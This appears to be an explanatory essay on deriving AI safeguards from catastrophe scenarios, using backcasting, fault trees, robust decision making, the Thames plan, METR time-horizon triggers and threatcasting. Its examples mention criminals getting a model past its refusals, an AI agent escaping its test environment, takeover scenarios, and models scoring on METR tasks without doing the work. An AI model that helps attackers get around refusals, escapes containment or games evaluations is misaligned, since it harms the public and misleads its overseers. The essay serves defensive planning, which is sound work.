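# Deriving Present-Day Safeguards from Scenarios of AI-Enabled Catastrophe under Deep Uncertainty

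## What it means to plan backwards from a feared future

Planning backwards from a feared future means choosing precautions by describing a catastrophe that has not happened, working out what would have to happen first, and looking for something people could do now to interrupt it. Safety engineers have reasoned this way about reactors and rockets for about half a century. Governments, AI companies and researchers now do the same for artificial intelligence because they worry about AI-assisted attacks, AI systems that nobody can stop, and small groups using AI to take power. They have much less evidence than the engineers had, because they have no record of past AI catastrophes to count and experts disagree about what the systems will be able to do in a few years.

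### The terms

A *scenario* is a coherent description of one way the future could unfold, not necessarily the most likely one. For example, a criminal group might use an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself, to break into the controls of a national electricity grid and leave the country without power for ten days. A *forecast* states what will happen, or how probable it is, such as "a 3% chance of an attack like this before 2030". A scenario can be useful when nobody has a reliable forecast. A grid operator who thinks through the ten days may notice that the restart plan depends on a phone network that would also have no power, and that discovery is useful whether the odds of the attack are one in ten or one in a thousand.

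Planners rely on scenarios under *deep uncertainty*. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, an introduction from the American research institute RAND, applies the term when the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, what the probabilities are, or how to value the outcomes. All three conditions can apply to AI. Well-informed people may disagree about whether better AI helps attackers more than defenders, how likely a serious attack is, and how much delay to useful products they would accept to prevent one. There is direct evidence of disagreement about probabilities. Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy research group, cites a large survey in which AI experts gave very different answers to the same questions, and their answers varied with the wording. It also cites a tournament in which experts and practised forecasters debated the risk of extinction from AI for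 months, but their estimates did not converge even though they had incentives to persuade each other.

*Backcasting* means starting from a described future and working backwards to the steps that would lead to it or prevent it. That future is the *end state*, which a plan aims to reach or avoid. In the example, it is a country ten days without power. A *safeguard* is any technical, legal or institutional measure that makes a catastrophe less likely or less severe. Examples include an AI model's refusal to help with hacking and a law that requires grid operators to keep manual controls. A *decision point* is the last moment at which someone can still choose an option. If manual controls take three years to install and the operator wants them working in January 2030, the decision point is January 2027.

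A *threat model* describes who could cause a harm, by what steps, and with what effect. The *threat actor* is the person, group, state or AI system that would cause it. In the blackout scenario the threat actor is the criminal group, but in a different threat model it could be an AI agent that leaves its test environment and reaches the grid with no human directing it. The choice of threat actor affects the method of analysis. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the standard frameworks for analysing cyberattacks were built around human attackers with fairly stable habits, and leave out AI systems acting on their own.

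### Robinson's method

The word backcasting comes from energy policy. John Robinson introduced it in *Energy backcasting* (1982), crediting the idea to Amory Lovins, who had used "backwards-looking analysis" in the 1970s to lay out what he called soft energy paths. In *Looking backward to the future*, Bendor, Eriksson and Pargman (2021) explain that a forecaster asks what would follow if something happened, while a backcaster asks what needs to happen to bring about a certain result.

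*Futures under glass: A recipe for people who hate to predict* (Robinson, 1990) proposed the method for studies looking 20 to 100 years ahead. *Back to the Future* (Damsø, Christensen and Kjær, 2014) lists its six steps: determine the objectives; turn them into goals, constraints and targets; describe the present system; specify the outside variables; build the scenarios; and analyse their impacts. Robinson's stated concern was with "how desirable futures can be attained". The method was therefore openly about values from the start, since someone has to say what is desirable before the work can begin.

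Damsø and colleagues tried a version of backward planning on the Danish Region of Zealand. Their end state was a region that runs entirely on its own renewable energy in 2050. They projected that demand, left alone, would rise from 96 petajoules in 2008 to 187 in 2050, but they found only 129 petajoules of renewable resources in the region. Efficiency measures could bring 2050 demand down to 75 petajoules, so the plan had to include them. They could work this out without estimating how likely Zealand was to go renewable, but they still had to predict demand four decades ahead.

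### When the end state is one to avoid

The logic changes when planners start from a catastrophe instead of the desirable future Robinson used. Zealand needs only one workable path, but it must complete every necessary step on that path, so missing the efficiency savings would make the plan fail. A planner trying to avoid a blackout has to block every path that leads to one, and there may be many, but can block each path by preventing a single necessary step.

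Engineers do this formally with fault tree analysis. The analyst starts from an undesired "top event" and works backwards through its causes, marking where several causes must occur together and where any one of them would be enough. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) defines a minimal cut set as a smallest combination of basic events that brings about the top event, and a minimal prevention set as a smallest group of events whose prevention guarantees that the top event will not occur. If every path runs through the same step, that step is a prevention set by itself, so planners look for steps that several paths share. This search is often useful in engineering, where NASA reports that commonly only 10% to 20% of the basic events contribute much to the probability of the top event. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) applied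 the approach to AI. It drew fault trees for a scenario in which an AI system far beyond human ability seizes control, and used them to look for interventions and for early events worth monitoring.

Is a feared end state easier to plan around than a wanted one? NASA gives a reason to think so. People can argue for years about whether an aircraft that flies lower and carries less than its designers hoped is a success, but nobody argues about whether a crash is a failure. Convergence Analysis leans the other way, on the ground that designing a strategy to achieve one particular outcome is more straightforward than designing one to avoid a whole set of them. The two claims fit together. Governments that share few values can agree that ten days without power would be terrible, and they may still have no complete list of the ways it could come about. (A wanted end state has its own difficulties,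 since people disagree about it and change their minds.)

A safeguard can also limit the damage after the feared event happens, rather than break a path to it. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, recommend bow tie analysis, which uses a diagram with an event's causes on one side and its consequences on the other. Preventive controls go with the causes and reactive controls with the consequences. A restart plan that restores power in two days instead of ten is a reactive control, and it helps whichever path the attackers took.

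### Two paths and one shared step

Suppose a criminal group wants to black out the country, and the analyst can think of two ways it might succeed. On path 1, the group uses prompts to get past a commercial AI model's refusals. On path 2, it downloads a model that anyone can alter and removes its refusals. Either way, the attack works only if the grid's control software has a flaw the model can exploit. The numbers are invented, and each assumes that the earlier steps on its path have happened.

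| Step | Path 1: commercial model | Path 2: downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| The group gets a model that will help | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| The control software has an exploitable flaw (shared) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The defences miss the attack | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| All three steps | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The defences do worse against the downloaded model because no company is watching how the group uses it. Multiplying down each column gives 0.02, and the two paths add up to 0.04.

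That sum is an upper bound on the risk from these two paths, because it double-counts the cases in which both would succeed. If the steps other than the flaw are independent, the exact figure is 0.039. Lundteigen and Rausand warn in *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA)* that the minimal cut sets of a real system are seldom independent, since the same basic event may belong to several of them. With probabilities this small, the correction hardly matters, and engineers usually just add the probabilities.

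If the planner halves the chance of a software flaw, from 0.4 to 0.2, the probability of each path falls to 0.01 and the sum falls to 0.02. If the planner instead halves the chance of a step that belongs to only one path, that path falls to 0.01 but the other stays at 0.02, so the sum falls only to 0.03. Achieving the same reduction without making the flaw less likely would take two such safeguards, one on each path.

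The comparison assumes that halving is equally feasible at every step. If the grid runs on thousands of old devices and a repair programme could remove only a tenth of the risk of a flaw, the sum would fall to 0.036, and the planner would do better to halve the chance that the commercial model complies. A shared step is a good candidate for a safeguard, but someone still has to find out what can be done about it and how much it would cost.

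### What the sum hides

An employee of the grid company could sell the group a password. This path needs no software flaw, and the analyst did not think of it. If its probability is 0.03, the true sum was 0.07, and halving the chance of a flaw lowers it to 0.05. The planner believes it is 0.02 because the upper bound covered only the listed paths.

Engineers have long known that a risk analysis can understate the danger by leaving out unlikely events. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981) describes an analyst who considers only events with a probability of about one in a thousand, adds a backup for each, and calculates a risk of one in a million. The analyst has left out events with a probability of one in ten thousand, which now dominate the risk, so the system is a hundred times less safe than calculated. The handbook concludes that when a computed risk is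 absurdly small, the system will fail far more often than that "in a way not considered".

AI makes the omission harder to fix. Jackson and colleagues observe that analysts can specify and bound the ways a system fails in nuclear power and aerospace. They cannot do this for general-purpose AI in open-ended settings. Pathways to AI catastrophe may also share fewer steps. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that which barriers matter depends on the pathway, and that human misuse, misaligned AI, failures inside organisations and competitive pressure need not follow the same sequence. The software flaw looked like a bottleneck partly because the analyst had listed two very similar attacks. Koessler and Schuett doubt that fault trees alone can give deep insight into AI catastrophes, where politics and economics interact with the technology. They advise companies to combine several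 techniques, including reasoning backward from a risk to its sources and forward from imagined futures to the risks they contain. Forward reasoning might reveal a pathway the analyst had missed, such as the employee with the password.

In the AI case, the probabilities are mostly guesses. If the defences miss a commercial-model attack three times in ten instead of one in ten, path 1 rises to 0.06 and the total doubles to 0.08. Halving a step that all the listed paths need still halves the total, whatever the other numbers are, so it reduces the total more than halving any other step. But the ranking of the remaining safeguards changes, because halving a step on path 1 now removes 0.03, while halving one on path 2 still removes 0.01. Jackson and colleagues find that most work on catastrophic AI risk remains qualitative, with few methods for assigning probabilities to scenarios, and that this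 makes it hard to use for setting priorities. One framework they review gives risk levels in bands, with the assumptions written beside them, which seems about as precise as the evidence allows.

Threat actors also switch paths when one is closed, whereas strengthening one valve does not make the valve next to it fail more often. Suppose the commercial developer makes its model impossible to talk into helping. Path 1 drops to zero and the sum to 0.02. The criminal group then puts all its effort into the downloaded model, which raises its chance of getting a willing one from 0.2 to 0.4. Path 2 alone now comes to 0.04, the same as the total risk before the safeguard. Repairing the software is harder to get around because the group needs the flaw on both paths, though it may still look for an employee to help it.

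### Acting without the probabilities

The usual way to use expert knowledge in policy is to predict, then act. Lempert, a RAND researcher, breaks this into three questions, asked in order: what future conditions will be, what the best near-term decision is, and how sensitive that decision is to the conditions. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that under deep uncertainty such predictions can often undermine trust and get in the way of good decisions. The alternative is to monitor and adapt, which means taking first steps that should do tolerably well in many futures, deciding in advance what to watch, and changing course as the evidence comes in. Water and flood planners do this with methods called robust decision making and adaptive pathways. The grid operator might repair the worst flaws now, track how well downloadable models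 find such flaws, and order manual controls once the models reach an agreed level. This works only if the warning comes early enough. If the controls take three years to install, a sign that appears one year before the attack comes too late, and the operator would have had to order them on a guess.

Any safeguard derived in this way raises three questions: how planners chose the scenario, how they derived the safeguard from it, and what would show the derivation wrong. Here the analyst chose criminals and a power grid, and a different choice would have led to a different weak point. Repairing the software came out first because both listed paths depended on the flaw, and the arithmetic only quantified this. A blackout that began with a stolen password would show the derivation wrong. So, without waiting for an attack, would a security exercise in which testers got into the grid as often after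 the repair as before it.

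## Robust decisions and decision points in water and flood planning

Water planners build reservoirs and barriers that must work for decades, although nobody can predict the future climate or population. They have developed two methods for planning under this uncertainty. In *robust decision making*, they test a proposed plan against hundreds or thousands of possible futures, find the conditions under which it fails, and amend it. In *adaptive pathways*, they put measures in sequence and decide in advance what will trigger the move from one to the next. Both methods start from the failure of a plan and work backwards to its causes. They have already shaped one matrix of the government capabilities needed in an AI crisis.

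### Testing a plan until it fails

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency sells water wholesale in a part of Southern California that was turning quickly from farmland into suburbs. Its 2005 plan relied on raising groundwater use by 75% and recycled water use by 600%, and did not account for climate change. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how researchers from RAND helped the agency test the plan in 2007.

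The agency first defined failure as a total cost, for carrying out the plan and for any shortages, at least 20% above the best estimate. The researchers then ran the plan through a computer model 200 times, up to 2030, with different assumptions each time about the climate, the price of imported water, the spread of water-saving technology, and how well the agency would meet its own goals. The plan failed in nearly 120 of the 200 runs.

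The analysts next looked for what the failures had in common. Of six uncertain factors, three led to high costs, but only in combination: rainfall fell by at least 10%, the share of rain soaking into the aquifers fell by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more severely than expected. If any one of these conditions was absent, the plan did reasonably well. Nobody had to estimate how likely a 10% fall in rainfall was, so ratepayers who doubted climate change could still accept that the plan would fail under these conditions. Lempert and colleagues report that the analysis helped the agency win agreement from such people.

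The last step was to amend the plan and run it again. One version kept the same early investments but had the agency compare projected supply with demand every five years and act if the gap passed a preset threshold. This change alone cut the failures from nearly 120 to about 30. The agency chose a version that also expanded recycling and the storage of surplus water for dry years, which cut them to 25. Adding every enhancement on the list at the start would have removed almost all the failures, but would have been the hardest to carry out. Most of the improvement therefore came from monitoring the gap and responding to it. In the model the agency always does this, but a real agency with a tight budget might not.

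Lempert, Popper and Bankes set out robust decision making in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) presents it as a combination of older techniques. These include assumption-based planning, in which an organisation looks for the assumptions that would make its plan fail if they were false, and scenario planning, whose practitioners often write only two or three futures by hand. Using a computer adds numbers and makes the choice of scenarios less arbitrary, because planners identify the important scenarios from the results rather than choosing them at the start.

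### Finding the futures that matter

A person can look through six uncertain factors, but Groves and Lempert (2007) had to deal with 16 in *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios*, a study of water management in California. Helgeson (2018) describes their method clearly in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*. The 16 factors were inputs to a model of city water demand on the state's south coast, and Groves and Lempert sampled 500 combinations of them. They compared 24 strategies and took as their base case the one that did best on the state's own demand projections. They counted the base case as failing in a future if another strategy beat it on cost by more than a chosen amount.

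They then used *scenario discovery*, a search for simple descriptions of the futures in which a policy fails. The usual algorithm begins with a box around all the runs. It shaves a thin slice off one side, choosing the slice whose removal leaves the highest share of failures inside, and repeats this many times. The final box is a scenario, such as "population grows by more than this, and saving water costs more than that". Two measures show how good it is:

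- *Coverage* is the number of failures inside the box divided by the number of failures everywhere.
- *Density* is the number of failures inside the box divided by the number of runs inside the box.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 runs fail, and a box contains 240 runs, of which 150 are failures. Its coverage is 150/200, or 75%, and its density is 150/240, or 62.5%. Shrinking the box usually raises the density and lowers the coverage. Adding conditions to the box's description may improve the fit but makes the description harder to remember.

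Groves and Lempert chose two boxes. In "Soft Landing", demand stayed low and the base case overinvested; in "Rapid Growth", it ran short. Together the boxes covered 75% of the failures using only three of the 16 inputs. Their densities, the share of futures inside each box in which the base case failed, were 63% and 61%. Those figures may be acceptable to a water board that wants a description it can discuss at a meeting. A planner trying to avoid a catastrophe should probably seek higher coverage and accept lower density, because a missed failure could be the catastrophe, while a false alarm wastes some money.

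The method also takes a lot of work. The National Research Council's *Sustainable Water and Environmental Management in the California Bay-Delta* (2012) lists difficulties for agencies, including having to rebuild their models to run far more often than usual and having to use unfamiliar statistics. The water agencies already had models to start from, but AI planners have nothing as well tested as an aquifer model for estimating how a licensing rule would affect the number of attacks.

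### Regret, and the line a probability has to cross

Groves and Lempert counted the base case as a failure when another strategy would have done much better. That is a test of *regret*, the gap between how a policy does in a given future and how the best available policy would have done there. If L(p, f) is the loss from policy p in future f, then

regret(p, f) = L(p, f) − min L(q, f),

where the minimum is over all the policies q on offer.

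Suppose a government has three AI policies to choose from. Policy A leaves companies to test their own models. Policy B adds a rehearsed way of shutting AI systems down. Policy C requires every developer of an advanced model to get a licence first. The table gives an invented loss for each policy in three futures, with the regret in brackets.

| Policy | Slow progress | Misuse | Loss of control | Largest regret |
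|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: company testing | 2 (0) | 3 (1) | 9 (6) | 6 |
| B: testing and shutdown | 3 (1) | 4 (2) | 5 (2) | 2 |
| C: licensing | 7 (5) | 2 (0) | 3 (0) | 5 |

A is the best policy if progress is slow, and C is best in the other two futures. But B has the smallest worst regret, so a government that wants to avoid a large mistake chooses B.

Whether the government should choose B depends on how likely it thinks loss of control and slow progress are. B's loss is one unit higher than A's if progress is slow or people misuse AI, and four units lower if people lose control of it. If *p* is the probability of loss of control, B has a lower expected loss than A when 4*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means *p* is above 0.2. B's loss is four units lower than C's if progress is slow and two units higher otherwise. If *s* is the probability of slow progress, B has a lower expected loss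 than C when 4*s* is greater than 2(1 − *s*), which means *s* is above 1/3.

Officials who disagree about the probability of loss of control may still agree on whether it is above 20%. An official who puts it at 25% and one who puts it at 60% should both prefer B to A. They may still disagree about C, since the official who says 60% may also think the probability of slow progress is less than one in three.

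After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism, and the US Congress promised to pay part of the losses from very large attacks if insurers would offer cover again. In 2007 Congress had to decide whether to renew the promise, and wanted to know whether doing so would cost taxpayers money. To inform that decision, RAND researchers ran a model with 17 uncertain inputs thousands of times, as Lempert and colleagues describe. The two inputs that mattered most were the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would choose to cover anyway.

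The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had assumed that this share would be zero and concluded that renewal would be expensive. At almost any other share, renewal saved money. Members of Congress therefore only had to decide whether they believed their successors would pay nothing after an attack. Many people found that unrealistic, and Congress renewed the law.

### The Thames and the order of measures

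A robust plan may still work for only a limited time. Haasnoot, Kwakkel, Walker and ter Maat designed the method in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013) around this limit. They look for each policy's *tipping point*, the condition beyond which it no longer meets its objective. A dyke might work well enough until the sea has risen by half a metre. Engineers can work out that threshold from the dyke without knowing whether the sea will reach it in 2060 or 2110. The planners then draw a diagram like a metro map, where each line is a policy that ends at its tipping point and stations mark where they can change to another line.

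*Scenario discovery*, an online guide from Uncertain Futures, notes that scenario discovery can help to find the tipping points. Helgeson describes a simpler case, Boston's reservoir system, drawn from work by Brown and colleagues. They set the lowest acceptable reliability at a 95% chance of meeting demand in full in any year, then worked backwards to find the combinations of rainfall and temperature at which the existing reservoirs would fall below it. They needed climate scientists only after that, and only to judge whether the future would be too dry or wet enough.

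The best-known plan of this type is Thames Estuary 2100, a plan to protect London from flooding for the rest of the century. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published it in 2012. The Thames Barrier has held back tidal surges since the early 1980s, but the agency expected the sea to rise by about 90 centimetres by 2100, and it also checked its options against a rise of 2.7 metres. It set out several routes that begin with maintaining and raising the existing walls and diverge later, so it did not have to choose a new barrier at once. It also asked planners to keep land free for the larger works so that those options would stay open.

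The agency watches ten indicators, or *signposts*, including the sea level, the height of surges and the condition of the walls. A *trigger* is the value of a signpost at which an agreed action starts. In its 2023 revision, the agency brought forward the raising of the walls upstream of the Barrier by 15 years, to 2050. It also set 2040 as the decision point, the date by which the government must choose what will replace or strengthen the Barrier so that the new system can work by 2070. The *lead time*, between deciding on a safeguard and having it work, is thus about 30 years.

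Planners have also designed triggers for things other than water levels. Helgeson describes a plan to expand Schiphol airport in Amsterdam, with more capacity and a new runway, that includes responses to what could go wrong. More noise is certain, so the airport pays for insulation from the start. The national airline might move its hub to Paris, so the airport tries to attract other airlines as a hedge. Emissions might rise, so managers monitor them, and an increase of more than 10% triggers higher landing fees for dirtier planes. An AI plan could divide harms the same way. Some are certain enough to deal with now, some deserve a hedge, and for others it may be enough to agree on a trigger.

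### How early a trigger has to be

Sea level rises slowly enough that planners have plenty of time to act. If it rises by four millimetres a year, it will rise 12 centimetres over a lead time of 30 years, so a trigger 12 centimetres below the dangerous level is early enough. But when an AI capability doubles at regular intervals, most of its growth comes at the end, so a trigger that looks very cautious may be too late.

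Suppose a safeguard takes 18 months to put in place, perhaps because a legislature must pass a law and a regulator must hire and train inspectors. If the dangerous AI capability doubles every three months, it will grow 64-fold in that time, so the trigger must be set no higher than 1/64 of the dangerous level. If it doubles every six months, it will grow only eightfold, and the trigger can be as high as 1/8. In general, with a lead time *T* and a doubling time *d*, the trigger must be no higher than 2^(−*T*/*d*) times the dangerous level.

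The best current measurements of this kind come from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do by themselves. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a model completes in about half of its attempts. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the longest horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025. Growth has been faster since 2023. METR's latest fit for that period, as of October 2026, is a doubling every 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which tracks the results.

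Assume that a serious attack on a power grid takes about a month of expert work, or 160 hours, and that the danger begins when an AI agent can do that much. With a lead time of 18 months, the trigger is as follows.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 18 months | Trigger, as a share of the dangerous level | Trigger, in hours of expert work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 | 1/64 | 2.5 |
| 129 days | 4.2 | 1/19 | 8.4 |
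| 6 months | 3 | 1/8 | 20 |
| 196 days | 2.8 | 1/7 | 23 |

METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, has a time horizon of about 12 hours. A government watching this signpost could still wait if it went by the older trend, but was already late by the newer one. The newer trend seems the better guide because the safeguard has to keep up with progress over the next 18 months, not the average pace since 2019. However, the newer trend is also less certain, and its interval puts the trigger anywhere from about 4 to about 14 hours.

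People close to the measurements have underestimated the pace too. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that forecasts made a month earlier already felt much too conservative. The record when they were made was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 would have taken it to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026.

A government can usually tolerate a safeguard that arrives too early better than one that arrives too late. Suppose planners expect the AI capability to double every six months and set the trigger at 1/8 of the dangerous level, but it doubles every three months. The capability reaches the dangerous level nine months after the trigger, and the safeguard arrives nine months too late. If planners instead expect a doubling every three months and set the trigger at 1/64, but the true figure is six months, the safeguard is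 ready 18 months early. During those 18 months, the government has to pay inspectors and the rules may slow down useful products.

The formula also leaves out the time before anybody decides. If evaluators need three months to test a model and ministers argue for another three, the lead time rises from 18 months to 24. At a three-month doubling time, the trigger then drops from 1/64 to 1/256. A government that drafts the law and recruits the inspectors in advance might instead cut the lead time to nine months, which raises the trigger to 1/8. The Environment Agency prepares in the same way by keeping land free beside the Thames. Shortening the lead time helps whatever the doubling time is, so it is more robust than improving the estimate of the trend.

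The signpost also has faults. METR had timed human experts on only five of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and had estimated times for the rest. Metavert reports that on tasks of that length, METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate because the model had found a way to score without doing the work. METR also corrected its time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, initially about 14.5 hours, by an amount equal to about five weeks of progress at the current pace. The most awkward gap is among the most capable models, as METR's file had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. The tasks are also mostly software work, so a government worried about biological weapons would need a different signpost.

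### Are there probabilities hidden in the count?

Most users of robust decision making also recommend choosing the policy that does well enough across the widest range of futures, a rule philosophers call *robust satisficing*. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) ask whether this rule is sound. They take seriously the worry behind it, that a policy that is best under one best guess about the probabilities may be catastrophic under other guesses equally consistent with the evidence. But they have doubts about what the rule uses in place of a best guess.

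A planner who counts the futures in which a policy succeeds appears to treat them all as equally likely. Mogensen and Thorstad note that Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta acknowledged in a 1972 paper on robustness that their score gives the same answer as assigning equal probabilities and valuing acceptable outcomes at one and all others at zero. But the method is meant for people who cannot defend any particular set of probabilities, including equal ones.

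Mogensen and Thorstad consider whether the planner could avoid this problem by counting probability assignments instead of futures, and preferring the policy that does well enough on most of the assignments the evidence permits. On one view of evidence, none of these assignments is the true one, so counting them does not amount to saying how likely each is to be true. They are unsure how many people this will persuade, partly because users of the method often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that there is a true set. The defence is weaker still for a count of futures, since exactly one of the futures will happen.

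The choice of futures can act as a hidden weight in the AI example. If the three futures have equal weight, B and C tie with an average loss of 4, ahead of A at about 4.7. If an analyst who knows a lot about misuse splits it into three futures, for biological, cyber and financial attacks, each with the same losses as before, C averages 3.2 over the five futures, while A and B average 4. C now ranks first only because the analyst described one danger in more detail. Splitting a future does not change the largest regret, because it only repeats the same numbers, but leaving one out can. For example, C has no regret at all if the analyst forgets slow progress.

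The ranges of the inputs have a similar effect. Experts usually set these ranges, and Helgeson points out that a wider range makes an input more likely to appear in the final scenarios. He also notes that scenario discovery favours one policy by design, because it divides up the futures according to where the base-case policy fails. The standard answer is to repeat the analysis with other policies as the base case, which gives planners several pictures of the problem.

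A better defence is to use the count only to find the conditions under which a plan fails, and then to assess explicitly how likely those conditions are. The terrorism insurance study did this. The Inland Empire agency did so in part, but it also compared plans by their number of failures. Even that comparison may not depend much on how the scenarios are weighted. If the adaptive plan's 30 failures are all among the original 120, the adaptive plan is no more likely to fail, whatever probabilities the scenarios are given.

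### How good is good enough?

Lempert, Popper and Bankes define a robust strategy as one with "small regret over a wide range of plausible futures". Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance on what counts as small, and the choice of limit can decide which policy is most robust. In the AI example, if a regret of up to 2 is acceptable, the compromise policy, B, passes in all three futures, and A and C pass in two each. If the limit is 1, A and C still pass in two, but B passes in only one and ranks last.

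Regret also depends on which other policies are on the table. Add a policy D, a complete halt to advanced AI, with losses of 10 if progress is slow and 1 in each of the other two futures. It does so well against misuse and loss of control that B now looks worse by comparison. With the limit still at 2, B passes in one future, while A, C and D pass in two. A proposal that the government may never have wanted has changed the ranking of the others. (B still has the smallest worst regret, at 4, so a government that looks only at the largest regret keeps it.)

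Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to an election in which a new candidate with no chance of winning changes who wins. They treat each probability assignment as a voter who approves of every policy that is good enough. They prefer a fixed limit on the outcome itself, because a new candidate can spoil the result when the standard is regret but not when the standard is fixed. With a limit of 5 on the loss, B passes in all three futures whether or not D is on the list.

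They also think a fixed limit suits catastrophes better than regret does. If the Earth became uninhabitable and nothing could have prevented it, the regret would be zero, but people would still call it a catastrophe. Lempert, Popper and Bankes had defended regret by arguing that officials want to avoid choices that will look foolish in hindsight. Officials do want that, but it is a poor reason to accept a larger risk of disaster. Regret is still useful in a future where every policy exceeds the limit, because it can show which policy would do the least harm and the limit cannot.

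The rule of accepting any policy that is good enough still needs a justification. Read literally, it would let a government adopt a policy that is worse than another in every future, as long as both meet the threshold. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest using the rule as a first filter and then removing such policies on other grounds. They are less sure that it beats other ways of combining many opinions, including voting systems that use no threshold. There is still little evidence that robust decision making leads to better outcomes rather than just better discussions. Mogensen and Thorstad observe that the methods are too new to have a track record over the long periods they are meant for, and Lempert himself lists more extensive evaluation of their impact among the work still to do.

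### Where AI differs from a rising sea

Unlike surge tides, attackers switch paths when a safeguard closes one. The insurance study covered terrorism, but it could treat the likelihood of an attack as another uncertain number because an insurance law has little effect on what terrorists do. Safeguards against AI misuse are meant to change what attackers do. If analysts hold the attacker's behaviour fixed while they improve the policy, they will overestimate how well the policy works.

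Letting the simulated attacker move second solves part of this problem. For each policy, the analyst works out which path would then serve the attacker best and records the loss from that path. The attacker's skill, money and aims can vary from run to run, as rainfall does. This method still covers only the paths in the model, and it needs estimates of how well each one works, which are harder to get than rainfall records.

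Attackers and AI developers can also hide what the planner wants to measure. Anyone can read a tide gauge, but a company may have a more capable model than any it has released, and criminal groups will not report how often their attacks succeed. A signpost that changes only when a model goes on sale may change too late for planners to respond.

The doubling formula also assumes that an AI capability passes through every level on its way up, but it may skip levels. If one model can do almost nothing towards an attack and its successor can do all of it, no trigger on that scale gives 18 months' warning. A planner who takes this possibility seriously has to put the slow safeguards in place before there is any sign of danger, and leave to triggers only what can start within days or weeks. The older methods allow for this, since the Inland Empire agency also made some investments at the start.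 But early investments would have to make up more of an AI plan, which would therefore save less by being adaptive.

### Triggers that start an action and triggers that start a review

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for RAND, covers attempts to predict when AI will be able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Language models did most of the drafting, and the researchers directed and checked it. The review finds that the predicted dates have moved earlier but remain too unreliable to plan around. It recommends that governments prepare for a range of futures and agree on "clear reassessment triggers".

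The triggers should be concrete, such as an AI system completing several-week software projects by itself, or AI carrying out more than half of AI research. Either would mean that planners who had counted on slow progress must revise their assumptions. The review also matches the type of evidence to the type of policy. Security measures should respond to what a model has been shown to do in tests, before anyone sells it, because a model that can help to design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Help for displaced workers can wait until the effects on jobs are measurable, but the system for delivering it takes years to build and so must be set up beforehand. For security, the review advises assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines, which has the same effect as using the faster doubling time in the table.

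Unlike the water planners, Sarma and colleagues warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI systems have already passed professional exams and outgrown tests that their designers expected to last for years, and policy changed little afterward. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their meaning when a model crosses them, and the right response depends on circumstances. Sarma and colleagues instead value indicators for giving regular reviews something definite to discuss.

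The history they cite can also support the opposite conclusion. Policy may have stayed the same because nobody had agreed beforehand to change it. The Inland Empire plan improved so much in the model because crossing the threshold led to action rather than another study. AI developers have partly accepted this reasoning by setting capability thresholds at which they promise stronger safeguards. But a badly chosen threshold could commit a government to an expensive response to a misleading test score, and METR's difficulties with long tasks show how easily that could happen.

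The main drawback of a review is the time it takes. If AI capability doubles every three months, it quadruples during a six-month review, so the trigger has to be set at a quarter of the level that would otherwise be needed. Sarma and colleagues accept that on the shortest timelines there may be no time to observe before adjusting. A government could avoid some of the delay by automatically starting cheap, reversible work when the trigger is reached, such as drafting the order and training inspectors, while reviewers decide whether to bring the order into force. If that work takes at least as long as the review, the review adds nothing to the lead time.

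## Detailed stories of the future in threatcasting and AI 2027

The water planners could test a plan against hundreds of futures because they had a computer model of the aquifer. People who plan for terrorism or advanced AI usually have no such model, so some of them write stories instead. In *threatcasting*, small groups imagine an attack on one person ten years from now, then work backwards to what defenders could do today. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) instead starts in the present and moves forward until AI has either killed almost everyone or come under human control.

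### How a threatcasting workshop runs

The futurist Brian David Johnson ran two early workshops with the Army Cyber Institute, a think tank at the US military academy at West Point. In August 2016, 25 people met for two days and looked ahead to 2026. Johnson's *A Widening Attack Plain* reports that they included soldiers, a New York police officer, a Citigroup employee and a writer of X-Men comics, and that they produced 14 futures. At the second workshop, in May 2017, participants looked ahead to 2027. The Threatcasting Lab's *Threatcasting West, 2017* (2017) reports that 47 people took part and produced 22 futures.

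In *Threatcasting*, Vanatta and Johnson (2018) divide the method into four phases. Experts first give 10- to 15-minute talks on subjects the organisers chose, and groups of three or four people write down the points that seem to matter.

In the second phase, each group rolls dice to pick a point from each talk, which stops people from choosing points that suit a future they already had in mind. The six talks in 2017 produced 90 points and about 9.4 million possible combinations, so 22 futures are a very small sample. The group then invents a person living in a particular place ten years in the future whose life the threat disrupts. Finally, it works through the same event from the adversary's side, asking what stands in the way of the attack, what technology and training it needs, and who has to help.

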